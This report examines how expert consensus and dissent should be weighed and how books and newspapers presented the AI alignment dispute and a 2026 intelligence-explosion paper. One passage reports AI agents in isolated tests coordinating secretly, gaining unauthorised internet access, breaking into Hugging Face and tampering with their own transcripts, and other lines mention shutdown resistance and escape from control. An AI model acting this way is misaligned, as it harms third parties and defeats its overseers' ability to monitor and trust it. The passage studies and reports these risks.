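The original team's *Reply* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) shows that Tol's correction turns about 300 neutral abstracts into rejections. Tol assumed that errors move every kind of rating in the same way. But when raters changed their minds about a neutral abstract, they moved it to "endorse" about 98% of the time and to "reject" about 2%. Using these proportions leaves the consensus at 97%. The reply is convincing, especially since Tol doesn't identify any of the 300 missing rejections.

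Tol's point about relevance is better. Most of the papers were about the effects of climate change or policy, and an expert on carbon taxes has no special knowledge of what warms the planet. By his calculation, agreement was about 99% in those papers and 93–94% in papers on methods and past climates, which are closer to the question of causes. (His lower estimate of about 90% requires a further assumption about misrated papers.) He therefore calls the 97% climate researchers' "vote of confidence" in the smaller group who study causes. That confidence may be justified, but it provides little independent check on the specialists' work.

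### Why a little dissent can help

In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén considers a non-expert who can't assess the evidence for a theory and knows only how many experts accept it. He argues that such a person should also consider how the experts came to agree.

One possibility, which he calls groupthink, is that once a majority had accepted the theory, virtually all the other experts adopted it regardless of the evidence. In that case, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the majority's. Something like this happened in France in the early twentieth century, after the eminent physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays. Several other French physicists said they had observed N-rays too, but N-rays do not exist.

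Unanimity is a reason to suspect groupthink, which tends to produce it. Social psychologists have found that the pressure to conform drops sharply once anyone dissents. So if a few experts dissent, that suggests the others could have disagreed too, and accepted the theory because of the evidence.

But five more experts on a theory's side also count in its favour, if they judged it for themselves. Dellsén compares the two effects with a formula for how strongly a level of agreement supports a theory. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

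support = log [ (a × g + b × (1 − g)) / (a × g + c × (1 − g)) ]

- *g* is the probability of groupthink, before we know how large the majority is.
- *a* is the probability of this exact level of agreement if there was groupthink.
- *b* is its probability if there was no groupthink and the theory is true.
- *c* is its probability if there was no groupthink and the theory is false.

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing this much agreement if the theory is true, and the bottom is the probability if it is false. The term *a* × *g* appears in both because experts who only follow the majority will do so whether it is right or wrong. The figures below omit the logarithm because it changes the scale but not the order. A ratio of 1 means no support, and a ratio of 4 means this much agreement is four times as likely if the theory is true than if it is false.

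### One hundred experts

In Dellsén's example, we know that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory, and we want to know what the opinions of the other 49 add. The probability of groupthink is 1%. Without groupthink, the 49 form their opinions independently, each with a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false.

Without groupthink, all 100 accept a true theory only if each of the 49 gets it right. The probability of this is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%. Exactly 95 acceptances are much more likely, at 18.5%, because a few people in a large group normally make mistakes. If the theory is false, the chance that separate judgements would produce either result is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion, so we can ignore *c*.

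Dellsén draws the groupthink probabilities (*a*) as a curve. To show the arithmetic, suppose they are 20% for 100 acceptances and 2% for 95. These are chosen values, not his. The ratios are then:

- 100 acceptances: (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.0057 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 3.8
- 95 acceptances: (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.185 × 0.99) / (0.02 × 0.01) ≈ 916

Someone who gave the theory a 50% chance after hearing about the majority would raise this to 79% on learning that everyone accepts it, but to 99.9% on learning that five experts don't. This is because unanimity would raise their estimate of the chance of groupthink from 1% to about 41%, while five dissenters would lower it to about 0.2%.

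With Dellsén's own values, support peaks near 95 acceptances, and full agreement supports the theory about as much as 86 acceptances do. We can reproduce the second result by choosing a groupthink probability of 0.6% for 86 acceptances, which again gives a ratio of 3.8. Groupthink is an unlikely explanation for 86 acceptances, but so many mistakes by reliable experts would also be unlikely.

The example holds even if groupthink doesn't usually end in unanimity. If we ignore *c*, five dissenters are better evidence than none whenever *b* increases by a larger factor than *a* as we go from 100 acceptances to 95. Here *b* increases about 32-fold, so groupthink could be ten or twenty times as likely to leave five dissenters as none, and 95 acceptances would still support the theory more than 100 would.

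### What the argument depends on

Dellsén doesn't claim that dissent always helps, and small changes to the example show when it doesn't. The calculations below keep the example's chosen values except where noted.

In the example, a consensus with some dissent is stronger evidence than a unanimous one only because of the 1% suspicion of groupthink. If groupthink were impossible, unanimity would be the stronger evidence by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

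The experts also have to be fallible. If each of the 49 had a 99% chance of accepting a true theory and a 1% chance of accepting a false one, the ratio would be about 300 for agreement by all 100 and only 1.6 for agreement by 95. Such reliable people would so rarely make five mistakes that the dissent would count against the theory. Dellsén therefore excludes claims that experts could hardly get wrong by now, such as that the Earth is roughly round or that bacteria cause tuberculosis.

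He thinks the argument applies to human-caused warming, and that 97% agreement is plausibly better evidence for it than 100% would be. That depends on how likely an individual climate scientist is to be wrong about it. He is right if the chance is close to one in ten, but if the evidence is now so strong that the chance is closer to one in a hundred, unanimity would be better evidence. Nobody has measured this chance, so it is safer to say that the dissenting 3% don't weaken the case much than to say that they strengthen it.

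The majority has to be large as well. In the example, if the experts judge separately, about 95 will almost always accept a true theory and about 56 will accept a false one. A split of 75 to 25 would be nearly impossible in either case. If we saw one, we should conclude that these experts are less reliable than we had assumed, or that something other than the evidence divides them.

The most demanding condition is independence, because experts can all make the same mistake without copying each other if they learned the same methods or have the same misleading data. Suppose that, if the theory is false, there is a 1% chance that the evidence is misleading enough to give each expert a 90% chance of accepting the theory. The ratio for 95 acceptances then falls from 916 to about 90. If the chance of such evidence is 20%, the ratio is about 5. That is still higher than the ratio of 2.4 for agreement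 by all 100 experts, but neither would justify much confidence. Although dissenters are good evidence against groupthink, they do little to rule out a shared mistake, since a few people may reject a false theory that has misled everyone else.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, draws a related distinction between experts who decide for themselves and experts who have different perspectives. Wright thinks both kinds of independence make a mistaken consensus less likely because they allow more varied criticism, but disputes a proof by Dellsén about the first kind. Experts who all decide for themselves can still have similar perspectives if they have read the same books.

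Dissent can also come from outside pressure. Cook and colleagues describe how the Western Fuels Association spent $510,000 in 1991 on a campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)", using dissenting scientists as its spokesmen. If interested companies can find or pay for dissenters in any field, a few dissenters are weaker evidence that everyone else was thinking freely. If such campaigns made five dissenters as likely as none under groupthink, at 20% each, the ratio for 95 acceptances would fall to about 93, still far above 3.8. Dellsén's argument can therefore still hold when some dissent is manufactured, and he concludes that non-experts shouldn't lose confidence in a theory just because its opponents have found a few scientists who reject it.

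### Whether any claim about alignment qualifies

A populariser could apply this argument to AI, and treat critics of a foundational claim about alignment as a sign of the field's health, only if a large majority of fairly reliable and independent experts accepted that claim.

In Field's survey, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is too small a majority. Dellsén's model counts experts who are uncertain as not accepting a theory, so the other 49% are all dissenters. The claim that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI had 35% support. Even the less foundational claim that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks had only 77% support, which is close to a split that the experts in the example would almost never produce.

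Narrower groups of experts agree more, but their members' views are less independent. None of the handful of safety researchers in Field's survey agreed that we can always turn AIs off. Their self-selection into the field weakens their agreement as evidence in much the same way groupthink would.

The 98% support for dangerous-capability tests and outside audits in the 2023 survey of safety practices is the closest match to Dellsén's pattern. But these are recommendations for companies, and people can support them whatever they believe about AI's goals.

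A larger majority would not be enough, because we also don't know how reliable the experts are. Climate scientists can compare their theory with more than a century of temperature records, but alignment researchers make claims about systems nobody has built. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on questions with known answers was almost unrelated to participants' estimates of long-term risks. A shared mistake is also a bigger worry in a young field whose members draw on many of the same early arguments. If 95% of alignment researchers came to agree about shutdown resistance, the 20% chance of misleading evidence might be a more realistic assumption than the 1%, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence than the same agreement about the climate.

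Dellsén's model also has no place for the many AI researchers who give a claim a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it.

### Panels that don't demand unanimity

Dissenters can be useful even when there are too many of them for Dellsén's argument to work. Beatty and Moore (2010) argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* that a lack of unanimity is not a good reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that demanding unanimity harms both their deliberation and their openness with the public.

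Suppose a panel of twelve scientists must decide whether a drug is safe, and they know that nobody will listen unless they all agree. Nine think it is safe and three have doubts. The panel can weaken its conclusion until all twelve will sign it, or the nine can press the three to keep quiet. Either way, the public gets a unanimous report and doesn't find out what the three were worried about.

Beatty and Moore think that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that deliberation improves when the majority has to deal with a minority it can't dismiss. They recommend "deliberative acceptance", a version of the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint acceptance, in which members agree to let a view stand as the group's even if some don't personally believe it. A panel can then state a single position while accurately reporting how far its members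 agree. This resembles the IETF's rough consensus.

Dellsén treats dissent as a clue that an outsider can use without knowing anything about the discussion, while Beatty and Moore think dissent helps through its effect on the discussion. Their argument doesn't depend on a 95% majority, so it can apply to alignment. But it does depend on the two sides engaging with each other, and experts can answer a survey without doing that.

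Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, argues that when scientists have no consensus, they shouldn't simply report the majority's view to the public, because this can hide the underlying reasoning and lines of evidence. If a panel on AI reported only that most of its members expect systems to resist shutdown, readers wouldn't learn whether the others doubted that systems will have goals or thought that the systems' respect for people's wishes would outweigh self-preservation. If a minority's reasons are published, a campaign like the one in 1991 can quote them. But that campaign found its spokesmen anyway, and a published dissent at least lets readers see how many people signed it and how the majority replied.

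## How popular accounts have presented the dispute

Most people are more likely to learn about the dispute from a book, an essay, an introductory website or a news story than from a scientific panel's minority report or the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky. These popular accounts differ in their claims, in how confident they sound, and in whether readers find out who disagrees and why.

Four examples cover much of the range. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the best-known popular case for expecting disaster. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site started by the video maker Rob Miles, introduces beginners to the risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises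 the evidence for governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed.

### How sure the writers sound

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This is narrower than their book's title because it doesn't cover superintelligence built by a better-understood method. But they present the outcome as certain if those conditions are met. Readers can't tell from the sentence that specialists' median estimates of an AI catastrophe have been between 10% and 30% in the surveys described earlier. Those estimates aren't directly comparable with the claim, since they include the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, but the difference in confidence is still large.

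Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a recommendation about how to treat it. Accepting one of these doesn't require accepting the others. Today's chatbots could be ordinary tools even if a later system isn't, and a government could sensibly regulate AI like other technologies while doubting the prediction. The description is the easiest of the three to check, and a reader who finds it convincing may not notice that the prediction needs separate support.

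AISafety.info uses more cautious verbs. The steps in its introduction have headings such as "AI may pursue goals" and "AI's goals may not match ours". But "may" covers a wide range of probabilities. A writer who thinks each step has a 90% chance of being right, given the earlier ones, could use the same headings as a writer who thinks each has a 50% chance. If the argument needs four such steps, the first writer should give the conclusion a 66% chance and the second 6%.

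### Who disagrees, and why

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss their opponents mainly to explain why those opponents' plans would fail. For example, they reject Elon Musk's idea that an AI that cares about truth would want to keep humanity around. AISafety.info's writers answer common objections one at a time, so readers get the sceptics' reasons in the words of people who reject them. This needn't distort the reasons much, since participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study could summarise their opponents' case fairly well, though they had spent weeks talking to those opponents.

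Narayanan and Kapoor are unusually open about what they leave out. They describe their aim as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and say they haven't tried to answer the arguments about superintelligence point by point. Readers learn that a rival worldview exists and which assumptions separate it from Narayanan and Kapoor's, but they have to look elsewhere for the strongest arguments for it.

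The safety report's contributors disagree with one another. They include Narayanan and Kapoor, as well as Dietterich, who refused to take AI Impacts' survey, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned about AI's dangers for years. In the first edition, from January 2025, they wrote that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI in the next several years "varies greatly". Some experts considered it implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group saw a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. This is more informative than "experts disagree", but readers still can't tell how large each group is.

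The Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, got wide agreement by leaving out the reasons. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed its single sentence, which states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence doesn't give a probability, a cause or a remedy, so people could sign it whether they feared terrorists misusing AI or AI with its own goals, and whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%. The statement was good evidence that prominent researchers took extinction seriously, but no evidence that they agreed about alignment.

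### A paper on the intelligence explosion

Journalists have to compress much more than book authors do. On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI systems that help to build better AI systems. Newspapers in several countries covered it within days. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its authors include Hinton and Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

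The mechanism has two parts. AI systems add to the research workforce, and that workforce then builds better systems, which add to it further. Chan and colleagues describe four things that could slow or stop this loop:

- Discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones.
- Computing power and data may run short.
- Some research tasks may resist automation.
- Some steps simply take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more.

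Several newspapers reported an estimate that a year's worth of AI progress could eventually take five weeks. The estimate depends on a number called *r*, which measures whether a growing automated workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of discovery. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, but below 1 it slows down even when AI does all the research.

Chan and colleagues take their values from an earlier study of three areas of AI research. On average, the returns to research labour were 1.40 and the measure of how quickly discoveries get harder was 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Because the two numbers differ by 0.39, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

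The calculation begins only once AI has fully automated AI research, and it assumes that *r* stays constant and no other bottleneck appears. The uncertainty about *r* is large enough to reverse the result, because in two of the three areas its 90% range extends below 1. At the bottom of one of those ranges, 0.73, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last if discoveries got harder at the same rate. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may have caused some of the progress.

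Chan and colleagues discuss these problems openly, but they put the ranges for *r* in an endnote. Their confidence also varies within the paper. In the abstract, they write that AI is "on track to automate most AI R&D work" within a few years, and perhaps all of it. In the body, they say only that full automation in that time "should be taken seriously". A reporter could quote either passage accurately, but readers would get a different impression from each.

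### What the newspapers made of it

The Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) that the newest systems are probably nearing the turning point. Olson (2026), writing for the American news site Axios in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported that the researchers considered an explosion far from certain. Anyone who read both could reasonably suspect that one was wrong.

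Exame stayed close to the original. Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains from automation "have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion", but that gains from newer systems "are likely approaching that threshold". Exame also reported that the explosion hasn't begun and described several of the obstacles.

Exame left out the definition of the threshold, which is in another endnote. The threshold is the point at which AI can keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues call this necessary for an explosion driven by software, but don't claim that it is sufficient. Both "turning point" and their own phrase "needed to trigger" suggest that it is sufficient. The claim that newer systems are close to the threshold rests on a single economic analysis from July 2026.

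"Far from certain" is a fair paraphrase too, since Chan and colleagues write that "there remains much uncertainty". But earlier in the same article, Olson wrote that AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion. Chan and colleagues write "could", and "will" is too strong even for models that have automated everything, because *r* may be below 1. A reader who stopped early would wrongly think the researchers had predicted an explosion from such models.

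The two reports don't conflict, because Exame's sentence is about how close present systems are to a threshold and Olson's is about whether an explosion will happen. Someone who put the chance of an explosion at 40% could agree with both.

Reports in Chinese and Korean left out more of the qualifications. 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, led with the five weeks. Articles in two Korean outlets, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) and *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”* (최, 2026), stressed the danger to humanity.

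| Subject | The paper | The report |
|---|---|---|
| A year's progress in five weeks | Possible about a year and a half after full automation, if *r* holds up and no bottleneck appears | 董's headline: a year's progress may need only five weeks in future |
| Automating research projects that take months | "Some tentative extrapolations" suggest mid-2028 | 정: the researchers think most could be automated within two years |
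| Human extinction | "At the extreme", a possible result of losing control of AI | 최's headline: an intelligence explosion means extinction |

董 and 최 both include, in the body of their articles, some of the conditions their headlines omit. 최 writes in the first sentence that extinction could happen in an extreme case. But someone who reads only the headline sees just the claim that an explosion would kill everyone. Chan and colleagues think it could also bring medical cures forward by years or decades.

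董 writes that the share of research AI does by itself is growing geometrically. The paper gives two figures for this, 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August, both from Anthropic. Two figures aren't enough to show that growth is geometric, and both describe one company's internal work.

Research centres sometimes simplify too. GovAI, where Chan works, published a summary on the same day, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. It presents the mechanism more boldly than the paper does, mentioning the obstacles only as things the loop could overcome and leaving out the possible shortage of computing power and the length of training runs. It also describes a milder worst result, leaving out extinction and saying instead that AI systems might escape control and "act to marginalize humanity".

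A summary like this can shape later reports. InfoCom's Greek article *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) follows GovAI's points closely, including the remark that "some experts" think full automation could come within a few years. InfoCom cites Axios for the reasons an intelligence explosion might not happen, although Chan and colleagues discuss those reasons at length. Greek readers got these caveats only because the reporter had also read Axios.

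Shortness alone doesn't explain the errors. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close* at The Next Web, summed up the paper in one sentence and still kept the essential word "could", writing that automating AI research "could trigger" an explosion.

### Missing opponents

The coverage was weaker at showing who disagrees. Olson lists reasons for doubt, but all of them come from the paper itself. Exame quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who called recent warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI strange because, he said, nobody is building more computing capacity than the people asking to be slowed down. This is a fair point about the companies' behaviour, but it has no bearing on whether the feedback loop would work.

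The Romanian site HotNews.ro, relaying a Guardian report in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, described LeCun as the third "godfather of AI" beside Hinton and Bengio and told readers that he had not taken part. Readers may guess that he disagrees, and he does disagree about the risk of catastrophe, but the article doesn't give his reasons. A person can also be absent from a list of authors for many reasons other than disagreement. HotNews.ro also reported that the researchers consider automated research the most likely source of an explosion, when they had only argued that it deserves particular attention in the near term.

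Field and colleagues found in their interviews that AI researchers are divided on this question, but neither Axios nor Exame mentioned the division. Although the sample was small, readers would have learned more about expert disagreement from it than from Huang's remark.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is a better model and presents the dispute in two sentences. Some observers think researchers who use AI to speed up their work are in the early stages of a self-improvement loop, while to others this "looks more mundane", like replacing paper with digital spreadsheets. Readers see two interpretations of the same fact, and the spreadsheet comparison gives them the sceptics' reason, but they don't learn how many people are on each side.

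### Present harms and future risks

Other critics care less about how newspapers describe future risks than about how much space those risks get. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It received more than 30,000 signatures and heavy coverage. Another group of researchers objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers and ignored the harm that AI companies were already doing.

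Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that media attention, open letters and social media made the dispute look like a war between two camps. In the caricature, the "Ethics" camp cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and the "Alignment" camp cares about extinction. The Ethics camp says that talk of extinction draws money and regulators' attention away from people AI is hurting now, and helps the companies that hurt them. The Alignment camp says that its critics dismiss catastrophe without good arguments, and that fixing only today's problems may be pointless if catastrophe follows.

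The usual labels make the division look clearer than it is. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, so "near-term" is the wrong name for them. "Long-term" may be wrong too, because AI that people can't control could do serious damage within a decade. The label "safety" doesn't clearly separate the camps either, since anyone whom the police mistreat because of a biased system also has a safety problem.

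The camps disagree mainly about how likely AI is to escape human control. The Ethics camp tends to consider this risk negligible or nonexistent for the foreseeable future. It also tends to give priority to people who are already disadvantaged, whereas the Alignment camp tries to protect the largest number of people, including future generations. But Bristow and colleagues find that both want stronger regulation, support many of the same proposals, and blame competition and weak accountability for much of the danger.

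Presenting the dispute as a choice between present harms and future risks clearly misrepresents what experts believe. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, most researchers thought that worsening inequality deserved serious concern, and the typical respondent also saw some chance of extinction or a similar outcome. Some evidence suggests that readers don't treat it as a choice either. In survey experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in 2025, headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it without making them less worried about immediate harms.

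Money is a harder case because a foundation can't spend the same money on both causes. According to Bristow and colleagues, one question that divides the camps is how much the two causes compete for resources. Still, some policies serve both. Chan and colleagues want governments to place independent auditors inside AI companies, and an auditor could look for discrimination as well as for agents that hide their actions.

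Some events also fit the concerns of both camps. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its AI agents cybersecurity tests that they were meant to complete in isolation. Chan and colleagues describe how agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident is an example of the loss of control that people in one camp have long predicted. It is also a harm that a company has already caused, which people in the other camp ask journalists to cover.

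Bristow and colleagues worry that once people see themselves as members of one camp, they will stop listening to the other. They value "surprising validators", people whose agreement carries weight because nobody expected it. An AI ethicist who says a takeover scenario is plausible can reach readers Yudkowsky would not. A newspaper that assigns every expert to a side makes such people harder to find.

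### The defence of one-sided writing

MIRI openly aims to persuade with its public writing. In its May 2024 communications strategy, it said its objective was to convince major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". MIRI's staff argued that politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that building misaligned, smarter-than-human systems will kill everyone.

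One-sided writing is easy to defend from that position. If you think a bridge will collapse, you don't spend half of your warning on the views of an engineer who thinks it will hold. If Yudkowsky and Soares softened their message to match average opinion, they would misstate what they believe, and readers might conclude from the hedges that they can wait. Readers also don't expect a neutral survey from a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

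The forum post *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* criticizes MIRI from the perspective of an outsider who has studied its arguments and finds the basic one "highly compelling". It points out that MIRI's leaders are far more pessimistic than almost everyone else who thinks seriously about the risk. Christiano and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah have engaged with the best arguments for years, so their disagreement can't easily be dismissed. The post concludes that when careful people hold such different views with such confidence, "we probably don't know what we're talking about yet".

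The post also objects on practical grounds that rival campaigns cancel each other out. If MIRI tells the public that alignment will almost certainly fail and other researchers reply that it can succeed, outsiders see experts contradicting each other and have an excuse to ignore them all. The post suggests a compromise in which both sides support working hard on alignment and slowing AI down where possible, though its writer isn't sure about it.

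A commenter replied that the messages conflict less than the post implied, because how likely someone thinks doom is doesn't determine which policy they favor. Someone who expects disaster may think governments would make it worse, while a fairly optimistic person may still want them to step in and end the race between companies. The post's writer accepted this, but thought it only made coordination more complicated.

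The bridge comparison also has a weakness. An engineer who warns about a bridge can usually show other engineers the crack, but most specialists who have looked at the arguments about superintelligence aren't nearly as sure as Yudkowsky and Soares. Nor can the two appeal to false balance, which means giving two views equal space despite very unequal expert support. Near-certainty of doom is the minority view, so a writer who divided space by expert support would give it less. They can reply that evidence should count rather than the number of experts on each side, but readers need to hear the other side's reasons to judge the evidence for themselves. A confident sceptic could also use the same defence to leave out the case for danger.

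Including the other side may not make an advocate much less persuasive. At the Harvard event described earlier, Soares spent much longer answering Kestin's counterarguments than making his own case, and most of the newcomers still left more worried than when they arrived. But there was no second event without Kestin for comparison, so we don't know whether Soares would have persuaded more of them by speaking alone.

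## Rules for writing about contested basics

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book to persuade, so they could decide how much room to give their opponents. A reporter or textbook author who wants to inform readers needs a rule for this. Dellsén compares the three that scholars have discussed most. Balanced reporting gives equal weight to every view that any relevant expert holds. Weight-of-experts reporting gives each view space in proportion to the share of experts who hold it, and weight-of-evidence reporting does so in proportion to the evidence for it.

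Much of the debate about these rules grew out of arguments over how newspapers cover climate change, where nearly all experts agree and the evidence is strong. The foundational questions of alignment have neither that level of agreement nor strong evidence, and each rule has problems when applied to them.

### Equal space for each side

The best argument for balanced reporting is that a reporter who can't tell which of two specialists is right can at least quote both fairly. The usual objection is that a lone dissenter then gets as much space as everyone else combined. Balanced reporting also gives anyone who dislikes the facts, such as a company, a reason to find an expert who will dispute them.

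Experts are deeply divided over whether capable AI systems will pursue goals of their own. A reporter who therefore gives each side equal space still has to decide how many sides there are. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Byrnes all worry about AI but disagree with one another, and LeCun thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely.

If an article gives the four equal space, three-quarters of it goes to people who are worried. If it instead splits the space between Yudkowsky and LeCun, it leaves out the typical respondent to AI Impacts' surveys, whose estimate of the risk is far lower than Yudkowsky's but several times higher than LeCun's.

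### Space by share of experts

A headcount doesn't require the reporter to judge the arguments. It also tells readers something they couldn't work out by studying the arguments themselves.

Wikipedia has a similar rule called due weight. Editors should represent each significant viewpoint in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, and leave the views of tiny minorities out of general articles. Editors count publications rather than people, so they can apply the rule without being experts.

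In coverage of alignment, each view's share of the space depends heavily on which experts the reporter counts. Suppose a reporter has 1,000 words on whether people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly. By Field's figures, the view that they can would get 350 words if the reporter counted all the respondents, and none if the reporter counted only the safety researchers.

Other fields have this problem too. The Reuters Institute's *A new vocabulary for journalism's growing problem with expertise* describes an argument on Joe Rogan's podcast about whether only people with credentials should speak on a subject. The argument soon turned into accusations of elitism and populism because the speakers had no shared way to explain why some claims deserve more weight than others.

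Allotting space by headcount also works poorly for probabilities. Even if every expert gave a prediction a 30% chance, a strict headcount would give it no space, because none would say it will happen.

Counting publications wouldn't help much. Christiano and Yudkowsky published their exchange on a forum, which an encyclopedia may not accept as a reliable source. Papers that take no position are also hard to interpret. Climate researchers may leave out the cause of warming because they consider it settled, but someone writing about image recognition may leave out shutdown because they have never thought about it.

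### Space by strength of evidence

Dellsén thinks weight-of-evidence reporting may be the best of the three. A newspaper that gave climate sceptics only 3% of its space would still make human-caused warming look less certain than a theory every expert accepts, because it would print no doubts about the unanimously accepted theory. But Dellsén argues, as the climate section explains, that a few dissenters can make a theory more credible. He therefore prefers to divide space according to the evidence, in which he includes the pattern of expert opinion.

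His complaint about headcounts applies only when a large majority of experts agree, and the foundational claims about alignment don't have that majority. The more serious problem is that people who study AI risk disagree about what counts as evidence. A reporter who gives weight only to real examples, as the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics tended to, has already taken the sceptics' side.

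Most reporters can't weigh this evidence themselves, so they will probably ask experts which side has the better case and end up counting experts again. Even supporters of the rule tend to conflate the evidence with expert opinion. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, quotes the journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody, who asks reporters to find out "where the bulk of evidence and expert thought lies". That works when most experts hold the view that the evidence supports. She and a colleague later renamed the approach "weight of experts", because in practice it meant reporting how expert opinion divides.

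### Explaining what each view rests on

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken (2020) offers a rule about what to say rather than how much to say. He starts from a conflict between two journalistic ideals, balance and reliability. Balance means reporting opposing hypotheses without favouring any, while reliability means reporting the best-supported hypotheses and avoiding the rest.

Balanced reporting misleads readers when one hypothesis has much better support. But a strict reliability rule would stop reporters from covering a promising idea that nobody has tested yet, or a minority's criticism of the leading view, and scientists value both. Gerken would let reporters include several hypotheses, as long as their coverage reflects "the nature and strength of their respective scientific justifications".

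Gerken's example is the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. A reporter following his rule could leave the claim out. If they include it, they should explain that it came from a discredited 1998 paper on 12 children, and that studies of hundreds of thousands of children in several countries have found no link. Readers then learn why scientists reject the claim.

With alignment, nobody can report how strong the support for a claim is without taking sides, but a reporter can still say what kind of support it is. Instrumental convergence is based on reasoning about what is useful for achieving goals. The claim that some current models avoid shutdown comes from experiments. Yudkowsky's claim that training won't produce the intended goals relies heavily on an analogy with human evolution. A reader who knows this can see why someone who distrusts analogies might accept the experiments and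 still doubt Yudkowsky's claim.

Gerken admits that his rule isn't always feasible. Reporters may not understand the evidence well enough to explain it, or may have room only for the conclusion. They are also under pressure to get clicks, and a surprising finding gets more of them than an account of how well supported it is.

### How readers respond to agreement and disagreement

Koehler tested whether quoting both sides misleads people even when they know exactly how many experts are on each. He showed 402 Americans how the Chicago panel of economists had voted on one of four statements. Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also saw a comment from an economist on each side.

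| Statement | Economists who agreed | Economists who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 93% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why US median wages have stagnated | 40% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 36% |

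On the first two statements, people who read the comments thought the economists agreed less, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the other two, the comments made little difference.

The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in people's ratings of how much the economists agreed. It may be larger in real news stories. In similar experiments with film reviews, the effect was larger when Koehler made people rate each comment before judging the critics' overall opinion. A quotation in a newspaper probably gets more attention than the sentence giving the number of experts who agree with it.

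*The Science Journalism Handbook* (2021) distinguishes false controversies from scientific ones, which helps to interpret Koehler's experiment. The experiment suggests that quoting both sides does most harm when the controversy is false. Reporters should be wary of doing so for recommendations that nearly all experts support, such as testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Quoting both sides is less likely to mislead readers about whether AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, provided they also see how expert opinion is divided.

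Telling people how many experts agree corrects their estimate of that agreement more than their own beliefs about the subject. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people, recruited mainly through social media. Participants first guessed, on average, that 85% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Some then learned that the true figure is 97%.

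The message raised their later guesses by about half a standard deviation compared with a control group. Their belief that humans are the main cause rose by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and their support for public action didn't detectably change. Sapienza and Zingales also found only small or inconsistent changes when they told Americans what economists think.

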